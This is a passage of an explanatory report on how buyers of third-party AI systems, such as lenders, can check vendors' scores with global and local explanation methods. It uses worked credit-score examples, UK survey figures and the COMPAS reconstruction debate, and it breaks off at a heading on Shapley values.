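# Explaining the outputs of third-party AI systems: global and local methods, and how much trust they support

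## What is third-party AI, and why must its buyer check the outputs?

A third-party AI system is one that a vendor builds, and usually runs, for use by another organisation, the buyer, which answers for the outputs it uses. Banks buy credit scores and fraud alerts, employers buy software that ranks job applicants, and firms of many kinds now buy access to language models. The buyer usually cannot look inside the system, so it needs some other reason to trust the results. Many buyers turn to explanations, in which separate software probes the model and reports which facts about a case, or about cases in general, drive the output. How much trust these explanations can support is contested and depends a good deal on what the buyer wants to conclude from them.

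In this invented example of a common arrangement, a lender buys a default-risk score from a vendor. For each loan applicant, it sends the vendor a record of income, existing debts, years in the current job and the number of recent credit applications. The vendor returns a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will default within twelve months. The lender sees the inputs and outputs but not the model's code. It also cannot see the past loans from which the model learned, so it cannot tell whether those borrowers included people like its own customers. It may not know when the vendor last updated the model either. If an update happened between March and April, two applicants with identical records, one assessed in each month, could get different scores, and the lender would not know why.

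### What a buyer can see

A buyer with the least access gets only documents from the vendor, with a description of the model and its intended use, and perhaps a summary of the training data and some test results. These can still be useful. A lender that serves self-employed borrowers, for example, can notice that the vendor tested the score only on salaried ones, and ask about it. But the lender can't verify anything in the documents, and an accuracy figure, even if correct, only describes how the model performed on the vendor's test data.

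Query access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, without seeing the model's parameters, code or training data. It lets the buyer run experiments. A lender can take one application, change only the number of recent credit applications from five to one, and see whether the result changes. It can also send in old loans whose outcomes it already knows and count the errors. Many explanation methods need only query access, but they may need many queries. For a model with 20 inputs, a method that tries every combination of inputs, each present or absent, must test 2^20 combinations, just over a million, to explain a single score. Practical tools therefore test a sample of the combinations, and a vendor that charges per query or caps daily queries limits how good that sample can be. For some purchased scores, the vendor also fills in part of the record from its own files, and the lender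 cannot vary those inputs.

The form of the output matters too. Suppose the vendor's system returns only "accept" or "decline", and declines everyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.13. Applicants at 0.14 and 0.60 then look the same to the lender, and experiments on the applicant at 0.60 will mostly show no change, since even halving the risk leaves a decline. If the system returns the probability itself, the lender can see small changes and choose its own cut-off. It can also check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten applicants who score about 0.10 go on to default. Many scores between 0 and 1 would fail this check, and some are only meant to rank people.

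At the far end, a vendor may give the lender the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The lender can then run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, and the vendor can't update that copy without the lender knowing. For suitable kinds of model, the lender can compute gradients (how fast the output changes, at a given point, as each input changes) instead of estimating them from trial queries, and it can record the intermediate steps of the calculation. But the weights don't come with the training data or the vendor's reasons for building the model as it did, and having millions of numbers doesn't mean the lender understands them.

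For a buyer that does not hold the weights, a test result or an explanation can also go out of date without the buyer knowing, because the vendor can change the model. The AI Consortium, a forum of the Bank of England and industry, discussed this in February 2026. Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) mention firms' limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules, and the limited control they may have over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that if a vendor replaces a model the buyer has approved, the existing contract may give the buyer neither adequate notice nor a meaningful right to assess the change.

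### Why the checking falls on the outputs

A firm that builds its own model can check its work along the way. It knows where the data came from, which variables the team tried and dropped, who reviewed the code and what the tests showed. If that process was sound, the firm has some reason to expect sound outputs. The buyer of an outside model has little of this information. It has the vendor's assurances, whatever the contract lets it demand, and the outputs, which are the main thing it can examine for itself. Yet the buyer is no less responsible for the model. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, has consistently said that firms cannot outsource responsibility to technology vendors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

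Some firms think that examining a model's inner workings has become a poor way to check it, even for those who can. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants expected the traditional approach to validation (independent testing of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use) to become unsustainable as generative systems spread. That approach focuses on a model's inner workings, and several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These are anonymous opinions from firms that would have to pay for the validation, so they are weak evidence that inside knowledge is useless, but they do suggest that buyers are not the only ones who rely on outputs. The complaint also applies to explanation methods, because the summary describes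 "inner workings" as how inputs map to outputs, which is what those methods try to describe.

Checking the outputs is difficult because the lender has to wait twelve months to learn which borrowers defaulted, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. It also needs many loans to estimate a default rate precisely. If 18% of borrowers at some score default, about 95% of samples of 100 such loans will show a rate between roughly 10% and 26%. With 1,000 loans, the range narrows to roughly 16% to 20%. A small lender may not make 1,000 loans at that score in a year, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time those loans mature.

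A buyer can get an explanation for any single case the same afternoon, even if nobody knows the outcome. I suspect most buyers would find that hard to resist, but it is a reason for some care, because a method that never uses the outcomes cannot check the score against them.

### Explanation, faithfulness and reliability

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Some models, such as a scorecard that adds 20 points for each missed payment, are simple enough that a reader can follow the calculation directly.

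A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole population of inputs. For the lender, it might rank existing debts as the biggest influence on last year's applicants' scores, followed by recent credit applications and then income. A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output. For an applicant who scored 0.18 against an average of 0.10, it might show that recent credit applications added six percentage points, debts added three, and a long spell in the same job subtracted one. Numbers like these, which divide an output or a model's general behaviour among its input variables, are called a feature attribution. Global and local explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For example, income may matter a great deal across the population but have little effect on the score of someone whose income is average.

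Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model really computes. A little notation helps to show what this does and does not involve. Write f(x) for the score that the model gives an applicant with record x, and y for what later happens, 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. One common kind of explanation is a surrogate model g, a simple model that somebody fits to imitate f and then reads in its place. To check the surrogate's faithfulness, the lender compares g(x) with f(x) over many records and sees how far apart they are. It needs no knowledge of y to do so. (Even then a close match is only partial evidence. If richer and poorer people live in different places, a surrogate that uses postcode may track a model that uses income almost perfectly, and give the wrong reason nearly every time.)

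Reliability is how often, and under which conditions, a model's outputs are correct for the buyer's use. To check it, the lender compares f(x) with y, without needing g. A model's accuracy depends on its use, so the same score can be accurate for the vendor's credit-card customers and inaccurate for the lender's car loans.

The field's wider vocabulary is less settled. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explainability" for the mechanisms by which a system operates and "interpretability" for what its output means in the context of its purpose. Many machine-learning researchers nearly reverse this. They call a model interpretable if a person can follow its mechanism directly, and use "explainability" for making sense of models that nobody can follow that way. A buyer who asks a vendor for "interpretability" may therefore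 get something quite different from what it had in mind. This report follows the researchers' usage, which is more useful for bought systems because it separates interpretable models, such as the scorecard, from the post-hoc explainability methods that buyers use when they cannot read a model directly.

### One score, three questions

Suppose the lender turns down the applicant who scored 0.18, and the applicant complains. An employee now has to defend or reverse the decision, and she might want to know three things.

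She might ask what the model responded to. She resubmits the record with one recent credit application instead of five, and the score falls from 0.18 to 0.12, so the model responds to the number of recent credit applications, at least for a record like this one. A faithful local explanation answers this kind of question, and that answer may matter most to a rejected applicant who wants to know what counted against him.

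The employee can't tell from one applicant whether the output is correct, because 0.18 is a probability, and neither a default nor a repayment would prove it wrong. She has to look at a group, such as 1,000 past borrowers who scored about 0.18. If around 180 of them defaulted, the score is about right for people like these. If 90 did, the score is twice as high as it should be, however accurately she has worked out which inputs produced it.

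Whether to act on the score also depends on the stakes. Suppose a loan earns the lender £600 if the borrower repays and costs it £4,000 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of p, lending breaks even where 600(1 − p) = 4,000p, which gives p = 600/4,600, or about 0.13. If the true rate is 18%, the lender would expect to lose £228 on each such loan, so the refusal makes commercial sense. If it is 9%, the lender would expect to gain £186, so the refusal was a mistake. The explanation is the same in both cases. Even a correct score does not settle the decision, because the break-even point varies between loans. On a smaller loan that still earns £600 but costs only £1,000 in a default, it rises to 0.375, and a correct score of 0.18 supports approval. The applicant may also have information that the model lacks, for instance that all five credit applications were for one mortgage.

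People easily confuse these questions, partly because "explain" is ambiguous. "The system explained its decision" can mean that somebody identified the inputs that mattered, or that somebody gave a good reason for the decision. A feature attribution identifies those inputs but does not, on its own, give a good reason for the decision.

### How many firms are in this position

The Bank of England and the FCA survey financial firms about their use of AI roughly every two years, and they published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% reported using AI, according to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. Materiality is a rating of impact, which in the 2024 survey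 could include the number of customers a model applies to, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency.

The upward trend looks clear. The journalist Declan Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third-party systems made up 17% of the total in 2022 and 33% in 2024, and 35% of the high-materiality group in 2024. The size of the increase since 2024 is less certain than it looks, because the set of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between 2024 and 2026, as Legal 500 cautions. The detailed findings generally describe only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector.

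The 53% may depend heavily on what a few very large institutions buy, so it is poor evidence about a typical small lender. High-materiality systems fell from 16% of the total to about 7%, although their number rose. Ten firms reported 62% of them, according to another law-firm summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Fewer firms in the survey reported a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy than of those they build. In Lewis Silkin's wording, 77% "relied on deep technical understanding" for the systems they had developed themselves, and 24% did so for third-party systems. Wraight states that these are shares of respondents, so 24% is not the proportion of bought systems that firms understand. If all 105 full respondents answered the question, 24% is about 25 firms. The answers are also self-reports, and firms may differ on what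 counts as deep understanding.

Even so, the gap is wide. The same survey suggests that buyers fill it with vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, which 81% of respondents relied on for highly material third-party systems. Unless the contract adds something more, vendor assurance gives the buyer documents-only access, so the buyer can read the vendor's claims but not verify them. Buyers seem to know this, because they increasingly press for contract terms such as audit rights, transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations, and terms on model updates. Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI for 34% of respondents, behind concerns about security and operational resilience at 40%. Applying model-risk principles to vendors' models was a governance difficulty for 54%.

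Firms also do more checking before they switch a system on than afterwards. In the 2026 survey, human approval, pre-deployment review and due diligence on vendors were common, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less so. This is a poor fit for a model that the vendor can change at short notice, because the buyer may be relying on a check of a version that no longer exists. A separate survey also suggests that ongoing checks are limited, though it comes from a compliance consultancy that polled its own clients and the members of a professional society. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) reports that 60% of firms have continuing human review of AI outputs and 38% have a formal programme to test or validate them. A person who reads outputs one at a time may catch an absurd one but is unlikely to notice that 9% of a group defaulted where the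 score predicted 18%.

The figures on explanation methods come from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which had 118 respondents. Of the firms then using AI, 81% employed some explainability method, and over half of firms used three or more. Feature importance, a general ranking of the input variables, was the most popular at 72%. Shapley additive explanations, which assess each variable's contribution by considering all possible combinations of variables, followed at 64%. Yet 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to reported only a "partial understanding" of their AI technologies, against 34% that claimed a complete one. The Bank of England attributed this largely to third-party models.

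The percentages count firms, so the 81% would include a bank that ran Shapley values only on its own fraud model. It therefore doesn't show that four in five firms were explaining the systems they bought. The mix of technology has also changed since the figures were collected. In 2024 the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and typically works on tables of named variables like the lender's. It accounted for 32% of use cases, while foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, accounted for 17%. By 2026 generative AI made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin, though the categories do not match exactly. A method that divides a score among twenty named inputs is obviously useful for a credit model but much less obviously so for a system that writes paragraphs, so the methods firms described in 2024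 may suit a shrinking share of the systems they now use.

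## How do global methods describe a whole model?

Most global methods alter past records, send them to the model and average the changes in its output. A global surrogate needs less access, because a buyer can fit one to scores it already has. Both approaches reduce thousands of outputs to a curve or a handful of numbers, and the buyer needs to know what information this leaves out.

A small invented model makes this easier to see. Suppose the lender's vendor computes its score, in percentage points of default risk, with a formula that the lender cannot see:

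f = 10 + 20M + 10D + 30MD

M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and D is 1 if the applicant has high debt. The lender also sends R, which is 1 if the applicant recently changed address, but the model ignores it. Each input is otherwise 0. The three inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores 35 or more.

| Missed payment (M) | High debt (D) | Vendor's score | Lender's decision |
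|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | refuse |

The term 30MD is an interaction, which means the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A missed payment adds 20 points to a person's score if they don't have high debt and 50 points if they do.

Three yes-or-no inputs give only eight possible records, so a lender with query access could submit them all and write out this table. It could not do that with twenty inputs, some of them continuous, like income. Global methods summarise tables that are too large to write out in full. This example is small enough that we can check the summaries against the full table.

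### Permutation importance

To find out how heavily a model relies on an input, the lender can shuffle that input. It takes 1,000 past records, deals the values of M out again at random, leaves everything else in place and sends the altered records to the vendor. If the new scores are much worse at predicting who defaulted, the model's accuracy depended on M. Write L for the penalty on an error (often its square), xᵢ for record i and x̃ᵢ for the same record after the shuffle. Then

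importance of M = average over records of [L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

This takes 1,000 queries per input for each shuffle. It also requires outcomes, which the lender may not have for another year. Without them, the lender can use the model's original outputs as the labels. The error before the shuffle is then zero, so the importance is the average squared change in the score.

In the example, shuffling M gives half of the applicants a new value. Their scores move by 20 points if they do not have high debt and by 50 if they do, so the mean squared change is ½ × (20² + 50²)/2 = 725. The same calculation gives 425 for D and 0 for R. The lender correctly learns that the model relies most on missed payments and not at all on the change of address.

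Importance measured against outcomes can be completely different. If every score equalled the true default risk, M would have an importance of 725 in both versions. But if missed payments were unrelated to default among this lender's customers, shuffling them would not reduce accuracy. Their importance in the outcome version would then be 0, even though the score relied on them as much as before. A vendor's chart of "feature importance" could show either quantity, so the buyer should ask which one it shows.

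Permutation importance has no direction, so the lender cannot tell from 725 whether a missed payment raises or lowers the score. It also hides interactions, because the extra risk from having both problems counts towards M's figure and again towards D's. And when inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them creates people who could not exist. In criminal-justice data, for example, shuffling age at first arrest can produce a 20-year-old who was first arrested at 45. The model's output for this person is still included in the average.

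### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence adds the direction. The lender sets M to 0 in every record, whatever it was before, and averages the scores. Then it sets M to 1 in every record and averages again:

PD(v) = average over records of f(v, Dᵢ, Rᵢ), where v is the value given to M

The first average is (10 + 20)/2 = 15 and the second is (30 + 70)/2 = 50. For D, partial dependence rises from 20 to 45, and for R it stays flat at 32.5, the average score. The method needs query access and a sample of records but no outcomes. For an input like income, the lender repeats the calculation at perhaps twenty values and joins the averages into a curve. This takes 20,000 queries for 1,000 records.

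The rise of 35 points for M is a correct average, but no applicant has that effect, since it is 20 points for half of them and 50 for the other half. The lender accepts half of the applicants who have missed a payment. An employee who reads the curve could easily conclude that a missed payment is enough for a refusal, because the average score with a missed payment is 50, well above the refusal line of 35. The usual remedy is to draw a separate line for each applicant or to vary two inputs at once. Varying M and D together reproduces the full table, but a model with twenty inputs has 190 pairs, and varying two inputs at a time would still not fully show an interaction among three.

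Partial dependence has the same problem with impossible records as permutation importance. Suppose a different model adds 40 points whenever an applicant's debts exceed ten times their income, which no real applicant's do. To draw the curve at debts of £250,000, the lender gives that debt to everybody, including people who earn £20,000. The curve rises sharply because of a rule that never affects a real applicant.

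Accumulated local effects avoid most of this by making only small changes to real records. The lender divides the range of debts into intervals. For the interval from £240,000 to £260,000 it takes only the applicants whose debts fall inside, scores each of them once at £240,000 and once at £260,000, and averages the differences. It does this for every interval and adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest:

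ALE(v) = sum, over the intervals up to v, of the average over records in the interval of [f(upper edge, other inputs) − f(lower edge, other inputs)]

Software then usually shifts the whole curve so that its average is zero. If everybody who owes around £250,000 earns at least £60,000, the ten-times rule never applies and the curve stays level there. The method also needs fewer queries, at two per record for each input.

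For M there is only one step, from 0 to 1, and every applicant can take it, so the accumulated effect is 35, the same as the rise in partial dependence. The two methods can differ only when inputs are related, and in this example they aren't. Accumulated local effects therefore average away the interaction as much as partial dependence does. They can also mislead on a long curve in a way that partial dependence doesn't, because the steps at low debt come from one set of people and the steps at high debt from another. The total rise from £10,000 to £250,000 need not match how the model's output would change for any one applicant whose debts grew by that much. Averages are also unsteady in intervals with few people, and the lender has to choose how many intervals to use.

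### Averaged Shapley values

An input's Shapley value is its share of the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. This share is the input's contribution averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. To get a global figure for each input, the lender averages the absolute values of its shares across many applicants.

The signs are dropped before averaging because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. In the example, M pushes some applicants above the average score of 32.5 and others below it, and its signed values average zero. The average absolute values are 17.5 percentage points for M, 12.5 for D and 0 for R. Percentage points are easier to read than the squared points of permutation importance, and the lender needs no outcomes to compute these averages. It does need far more queries, because it must compute a local explanation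 for every applicant in the sample.

The average measures only how far an input typically moves the score from the mean. It drops the signs, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect. It again hides the interaction, because M's share is 21.25 points for applicants with high debt and 13.75 for those without. The ratio of M's importance to D's is 1.4 by this method and 1.7 by permutation importance. Both ratios are correct, but this method averages sizes and permutation importance averages squares, so a buyer who compares "importance" figures from two vendors may be comparing different quantities. Many tools plot the individual values as a cloud of points instead of averaging them, which keeps the signs and some trace of the interaction.

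### Global surrogates

The remaining method is the surrogate model, which *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of explanation methods for neural networks, calls distillation. The lender collects records with the vendor's scores, picks a kind of model that a person can read, and chooses the version g that minimizes the average of (f(x) − g(x))². It then tests g on records it held back.

In the example, the best surrogate that only adds up separate effects is

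g = 2.5 + 35M + 25D

The surrogate g correctly gives R a weight of zero, and it explains 89% of the variance in the vendor's scores (the average squared error is 56.25, against a variance of 518.75). But g gives 37.5 to an applicant with only a missed payment, which would mean a refusal, while the vendor scores the same applicant 30 and the lender accepts. Such applicants are a quarter of the population, so g gets 25% of the decisions wrong. For the lender's purposes, this error rate matters more than the variance explained, and it is just as easy to calculate, by counting how often f and g fall on different sides of 35.

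The missing 11% is exactly the interaction, which an additive model cannot express. A small decision tree that splits on M and then on D would reproduce the vendor's scores perfectly. But the lender has to choose a kind of surrogate before it knows what kind of model the vendor uses, and a more complex surrogate is harder to read, which makes it less useful as an explanation.

A surrogate's great advantage is that a buyer with enough scored records can build one without querying the model. But the lender then no longer controls what varies. When it changes M in one record and resubmits it, any change in the score comes from M. When it uses past records instead, applicants who missed payments may also differ from those who didn't in other ways, recorded or not. This lack of control causes most of the difficulties with surrogates of real commercial scores.

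### Imitating vendors' scores

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for people who cannot query the model. It needs a table of past cases with the vendor's score, what later happened, and some or all of the inputs. The user fits two transparent models to this table, a mimic that predicts the vendor's score and an outcome model that predicts what happened. Both have the same form and are fitted to the same cases, so a difference between them is more likely to reflect a difference between the scores and the outcomes than an artifact of the fitting. If a lender's mimic gave a missed payment much more weight than its outcome model did, the lender would have reason to suspect that the vendor's score exaggerated the importance of missed payments.

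The form they chose is a sum of curves, one for each input, with optional terms for pairs of inputs:

prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives log-odds, which a standard formula turns into a probability. Because each input has its own curve, an auditor can subtract the outcome model's curve for, say, age from the mimic's and see where the score is harsher or milder than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for these differences. When a score did not rise steadily with risk, they rescaled it before the comparison, because a quirk of the vendor's scale could otherwise be mistaken for a real difference.

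They first tried the method on two scores they already knew something about. One was a published formula for predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they stopped. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for a bulge in the clothing and for the sight or sound of criminal activity. From 126,457 stops with 40 recorded inputs, the mimic recovered these weights and gave every other input zero. The second score was a Chicago police rating of the risk of involvement in a shooting. The released data had 16 inputs, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic gave importance only to those eight. These results are encouraging, but the New York formula was about as easy a target as possible, with no interactions and nothing missing from the data.

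The two commercial scores were harder. Lending Club, an online lending company, published its own risk ratings and loan results, and Tan and colleagues used matured loans from 2007 to 2011. Their outcome model showed that a home mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than from 2009 onwards. The corresponding effect was much weaker in the mimic. They suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model conservatively and with a delay. That explanation is a guess, but a buyer of the score would want to know about the pattern, and the researchers could find it without suspecting mortgages in advance.

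The other commercial score was COMPAS, which US authorities use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The mimic and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences, but the mimic assigned higher risk to Black defendants and to women, and lower risk to white defendants, than the outcome model did. The mimic also assigned low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, for whom the outcome model showed the highest risk.

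It is unclear how much of this is true of COMPAS, because the model imitated it poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 2.9, so an error of 2 would leave about half of the variance unexplained. Random forests, which are far more flexible, did no better. Adding 3,000 people with scores but no outcomes only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98.

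Tan and colleagues concluded that the main problem was missing inputs, and devised a test for them. If the vendor used a fact that the auditor lacks, and that fact helps to predict the outcome, then the mimic and the outcome model should make errors on the same people. For COMPAS, the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13. For the other three scores, it was close to zero. A buyer could run this test on its own records. The test would not detect an input that the vendor uses but that doesn't help to predict outcomes, which may be the input the buyer most wants to know about.

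### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores. The vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the full formula secret. Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes several analyses, including a fitted model of the score.

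ProPublica used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, to estimate how likely a defendant's score was to be medium or high rather than low. The regression covered 6,172 defendants. Its inputs were race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjustment for the other factors. The regression was meant to test for racial disparity, not to recover the vendor's formula, and one of its inputs, reoffending in the next two years, could hardly have been an input to the score. But a regression fitted to a score and then used to infer what drives it is in effect a global surrogate.

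Even within the surrogate, the 45% matches the published coefficients for only one type of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who was charged with a felony, had no prior offences and did not go on to reoffend. His probability of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. For an otherwise similar man under 25 with three prior offences, the probabilities are 64% and 74%, a relative difference of only 16%. The surrogate has a single coefficient for race, but how much race changes the probability depends on the defendant's other characteristics.

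Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) raised a more basic objection in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, that the regression misrepresented the shape of the relationship between age and the score. The vendor's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score in which age and age at first arrest each have a constant weight and are the only inputs that can lower the score. A person whose first arrest is the current one, and who has no other risk factors, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. Rudin and colleagues plotted unrounded scores against age and looked at the lower edge of the points, which would be a straight line if the guide were right.

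For the general score, the edge was bent, falling by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. On this reconstruction, a 25-year-old gets 0.87 more points than a 45-year-old with the same record, yet ProPublica's regression put both in the same age band. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the first version of the same paper, reports a median age at assessment of 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones. If Black defendants are also younger within a band, the regression's coefficient for race will include some of the effect of youth, because the regression does not account for age differences within bands.

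They then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. For the general score, the typical error of their best model was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history.

The argument about age seems sound within its scope, but the conclusion about race is less certain. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, so they had to assume that people with the lowest possible values on those items appear at most ages. They fitted the curve for the general score to only 100 people, and they state that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. Including race slightly improved the predictions in all eight of their comparisons, which fits a weak dependence on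 race better than none. ProPublica's coefficient is therefore probably too large, but it is hard to tell by how much.

ProPublica also had evidence that needed no fitted model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white ones. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp disputed ProPublica's claim of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Rudin and colleagues contested what the error rates mean, and found that a rule predicting a new arrest for everybody aged 24 or under produced a gap of about 10 percentage points in the same direction. Differences in age could therefore account for a good part of the gap ProPublica found, though on these figures not obviously all of it.

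Northpointe also replied, calling the equation in its guide "clearly informal" and saying that how the model transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), who quote the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the model does transform age, as they had conjectured. If so, an agency that relied on the printed equation misunderstood the product it was using, which illustrates how little a vendor's documents can establish about its model.

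The reply also cast doubt on one of the reconstruction's more surprising results, Rudin and colleagues' finding that COMPAS scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. Northpointe pointed out that its software counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they began to see a clearer relationship, and they accepted that cleaner data might recover it. They had also described COMPAS as using up to 137 variables. In an earlier controversy, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had said that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues agreed in their 2020 rejoinder that the violence score uses at most 26.

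The two attempts to imitate COMPAS also conflict on age. Tan and colleagues' mimic gives low risk to defendants aged 18 and 19, while in Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction age adds most to the score for the youngest defendants. Both used mostly the same public data and assumed that the score is a sum of separate terms. Rudin and colleagues argue that a mimic fitted to incomplete data gets the age curve wrong because it uses age to stand in for questionnaire answers that correlate with age. Only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so chance may also have played a part.

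When several imitations fit about equally well, it may be better to report all of them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes a measure called model class reliance, which gives the lowest and highest importance that an input has in any model of a chosen kind that performs well enough, rather than its importance in a single fitted model. The paper applies this to race and sex in the Broward County data. An auditor could conclude from a narrow range that the data establish the role of race, but if the range were wide, somebody could pick a well-fitting model to support either side. The range covers only the kinds of model and the inputs that the auditor included, so it does not make up for a data set with half the questionnaire missing.

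Query access would have settled part of this quickly. Anyone who could submit one defendant's answers at ages 20, 30 and 40, with everything else unchanged, could see how age changed the score. Rudin and colleagues quote the company's reply that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. The journalists and academics who argued over the formula did not have that access. The effect of race would be harder to measure, even with queries, because the equation in the guide has no term for race. Any effect would have to come through answers that differ between groups, perhaps to questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. To measure that, an auditor would need real defendants' answers as well as access to the model.

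## How do local methods explain one output?

In the lender's example, only applicants with both a missed payment and high debt (M = 1 and D = 1) reach the refusal line, with a score of 70. Suppose one of them asks why the lender turned her down. The average effect of a missed payment is 35 points, but this applicant would score 20 without hers, so it added 50 points to her score. Local methods start from her record instead of the average. The best known are LIME, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactual explanations, and a buyer can run versions of all of them with query access alone. The lender sends the vendor altered copies of her record and compares the results. The methods differ in which copies the lender sends and how it uses the results.

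### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses a simple surrogate model that only has to imitate the complex model near one record. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* because a simple model may be able to imitate a complex one in a small enough area even if it cannot do so everywhere.

The user first describes the record in terms that a person can read. For a loan application these can be the inputs themselves. For a text they are words, each present or absent, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels, each visible or greyed out. Software then makes thousands of copies with some of these elements changed or missing, sends every copy to the model and notes the output. It gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the original record x:

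weight(z) = exp(−d(x, z)²/σ²)

Finally, it fits a linear model g to the outputs, limiting how many inputs g may use and choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))². The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The user decides how many copies to send. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in one set of experiments. They report that with 5,000 copies, a laptop could explain a random forest's prediction in under three seconds, but that speed depends on having the model on the same machine. If a vendor charged a penny per query, 5,000 queries would cost £50, which is a lot to spend explaining a loan that might earn the lender £600.

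The setting σ controls the width of the neighbourhood, meaning how quickly a copy loses influence as it becomes less like the original. In the example, the lender can send all eight possible records. If the squared distance is simply the number of inputs changed, LIME gives these results, with a coefficient of 0 for R throughout:

| Neighbourhood | Coefficient of M | Coefficient of D | g for this applicant (true score 70) | g for somebody with neither problem (true score 10) |
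|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 35 | 25 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| σ = 1 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 67.8 | −6.0 |
| Very narrow | 50 | 40 | 70 | −20 |

With a very wide neighbourhood, all eight records count almost equally, and LIME reproduces the global surrogate, 2.5 + 35M + 25D. With a very narrow one, only the copies that differ from the applicant's record in a single input matter. She would score 20 without the missed payment and 30 without the high debt, so the coefficients are 50 and 40. Each correctly describes how one change would affect her score, but adding them together would be a mistake, because it would give somebody with neither problem a default risk of minus 20%.

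So the lender can report that her missed payment counts for 35 points, or 50, or anything in between, without making a mistake. If the lender doesn't choose a width, the software uses its default. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in its guide to explanation methods, *Annexe 3*, that nobody has settled how to define the neighbourhood properly and that small changes in its scale can lead to very different explanations.

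Random sampling also adds some noise. With twenty inputs, the lender can send only a sample of the possible copies. In a narrow neighbourhood, most of those copies carry almost no weight, so the result depends on a few of them and can change when the lender runs the software again. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a later paper on LIME, argues that fitting these explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A buyer can check by explaining the same case several times, which takes little staff time.

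There is decent evidence that LIME can find the inputs that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, and they knew which words those were. LIME consistently found over 90% of them. But a person could have read these models directly, and the test did not cover the sizes of the coefficients.

### Shapley values

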